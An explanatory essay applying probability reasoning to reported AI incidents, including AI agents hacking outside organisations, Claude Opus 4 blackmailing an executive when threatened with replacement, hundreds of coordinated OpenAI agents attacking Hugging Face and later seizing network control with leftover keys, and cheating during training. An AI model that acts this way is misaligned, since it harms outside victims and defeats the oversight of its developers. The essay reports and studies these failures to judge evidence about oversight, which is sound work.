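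Even a rough estimate of how likely a search was to catch an incident helps a reader interpret a search that found nothing. In August 2026, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Suppose a reader had previously thought there was a 20% chance of such an incident. If the scan had a 75% chance of catching it, the reader should lower that estimate to about 6%. If the scan had only a 13% chance, the estimate should fall to about 18%. Either result is more reassuring than having no report from an organisation that has not looked.

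### How complete was Anthropic's review?

Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. If the review found only half of such runs, the true rate was about one in 11,750.

The review could miss an attack by failing to recognise it or by never looking at the right transcript. The second happened in July, when the search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

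In the later search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found all four known incidents again.

The four known incidents served as planted faults. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time, while one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. So finding all four is fairly good evidence that the search was not very poor. But Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, and a new kind might have been harder to recognise. Claude was also judging other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding altered transcripts of several unfamiliar kinds of attack among the real ones.

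Even if the count is accurate, one in 23,500 is not a good forecast of how Claude behaves for customers, because the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had instructions to break into a target. The figure also doesn't measure how often Claude attacked when it had a real opportunity. If, for example, only 600 of the 141,006 runs had both an open connection and a real target that looked relevant to the task, the rate in those runs would be one in 100. A low overall rate could mean that Claude usually refrained from attacking or that it rarely had the opportunity.

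### The blackmail test

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, so the model as tested was clearly capable of blackmail and very likely to resort to it in that scenario.

A reader should make a much smaller change to their estimate of how the model behaves for customers. Removing one instruction reduced the next version's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, and few real situations combine a threat of replacement, a damaging secret and no honest way out.

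How Anthropic discovered the blackmail suggests that its oversight works. Its own staff first found the behaviour in a planned test that harmed nobody, and they reported it when they released the model. But the follow-up researchers had revised the scenario to elicit bad behaviour, so finding it was less impressive than noticing something subtle in ordinary use. If half of companies with working oversight and a quarter of those with poor oversight would run and publish such a test, the result raises the probability of working oversight from 50% to 67%, though it is evidence only that oversight finds problems.

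The follow-up with 16 models is more informative about future models. High blackmail rates in models from several companies suggest a cause in the training methods or data that developers share. Until developers change these, a reader should expect some new models to have the same tendency. Later Claude models' perfect scores are a good sign, but results on unfamiliar tests should count for more.

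### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that the models OpenAI tested were dangerous under the test conditions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's products are dangerous, because most of the agents ran on a model that was never on sale and the rest ran without the usual safeguards.

To assess OpenAI's oversight, a reader can start with the table for failures that victims find, which lowers the probability that the oversight works from 50% to 15%. The probability then rises because OpenAI's own alert would probably have led it to the attack anyway, and because OpenAI published an account of the warnings it had missed. If a company with working oversight is three times as likely to have such an alert and publish such an account as one with poor oversight, the probability rises to about 35%, which is still below the 50% from before the attack.

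A LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, calls it very lucky that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise outsiders would know nothing about OpenAI's severe internal failures. OpenAI's staff would probably have found out anyway, but it is much less certain that they would have told the public. If the post is right, other developers' agents may have attacked those developers' own networks, with no outside victim to reveal it. Observers should then worry more about the whole industry, including companies that have reported no failures.

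OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But a similar combination had begun to appear in May. An agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents later found such notes and added their own. An OpenAI team observed some of this activity about two weeks later, so the company had a chance to predict the July attack.

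When OpenAI reviewed its records, it also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This suggests that training was a cause as well as one badly designed test, which should make a reader more worried about OpenAI's future models unless the training changes. OpenAI's expensive new monitoring and its pause in training are reasons to worry somewhat less.

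### When do two failures count as two?

A model's second failure may be almost as informative as its first, or it may add nothing. In the original example, a failure that the testers found had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 in favour of danger, which raised the probability of danger from 20% to 62.5%. A second failure would raise it to about 92% if it were entirely separate evidence, or to about 71% if it were partly new evidence, with a ratio of 1.5 once the reader knew about the first. If the second failure was certain to follow from the first, the probability should stay at 62.5%.

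The apparent scale of the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on whether one counts attacks, agents or actions. It was one attack by about 700 agents, which took roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. The agents did not make 700 separate decisions to attack, because they were reading the same message board. Wijk and colleagues examined the runs of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

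Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent observations a group like this is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour, from 0 if they act independently to 1 if they always act alike. With 700 agents, the effective number of independent agents is about 10 at a correlation of only 0.1, and about two at 0.5. The total number of agents still matters for estimating how much damage they could do, but it greatly exaggerates the amount of evidence about how often a new agent would misbehave by itself.

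The same set of failures can provide more independent evidence about one claim than about another. Anthropic's four incidents are largely one piece of evidence about oversight, because all of them depended on an internet connection that nobody had checked. They are closer to four pieces of evidence about the models, because each involved a different model. But even these are not fully independent, since the models came from one developer and received similar instructions.

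In AISI's incident, Claude Mythos 5 again took harmful actions on the real internet, this time with a different tester and task. Anthropic noted that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so a false statement about internet access cannot explain both incidents. That makes a fault in the model more likely.

OpenAI's second serious incident depended partly on its first. On July 19, agents running a different internal model used keys and code left behind by agents from the earlier attack to take administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. This is evidence that a second model would use stolen access, but much weaker evidence that it could have obtained that access on its own.

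Readers can also count one event twice when more than one report describes it. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators all published reports on the same attack. OpenAI's technical report drew on the investigators' findings, and the investigators worked from transcripts OpenAI supplied. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between either and Hugging Face, which had its own records. METR's list of 44 earlier incidents can also lead to double counting, because it drew partly on system cards that readers may already have taken into account.

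Outsiders often struggle to tell whether two reports share a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out details such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. Without these details, two cases of an agent deleting the same kind of file may look like one recurring fault, even if one agent misunderstood its instructions and the other was hiding its work. Until the details are available, a reader should calculate the result once assuming a shared cause and once assuming separate causes, and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

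A repeated failure with a known cause is most informative after a company says it has fixed that cause. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a fix worked, and thinks the failure has a 5% chance of returning within a year if it did and a 60% chance if it did not. If the failure returns within that year, the reader's confidence should fall to about 16%. The reader has then learned a great deal about whether the company can correct the problem, even if they have learned almost nothing new about why the model misbehaves.
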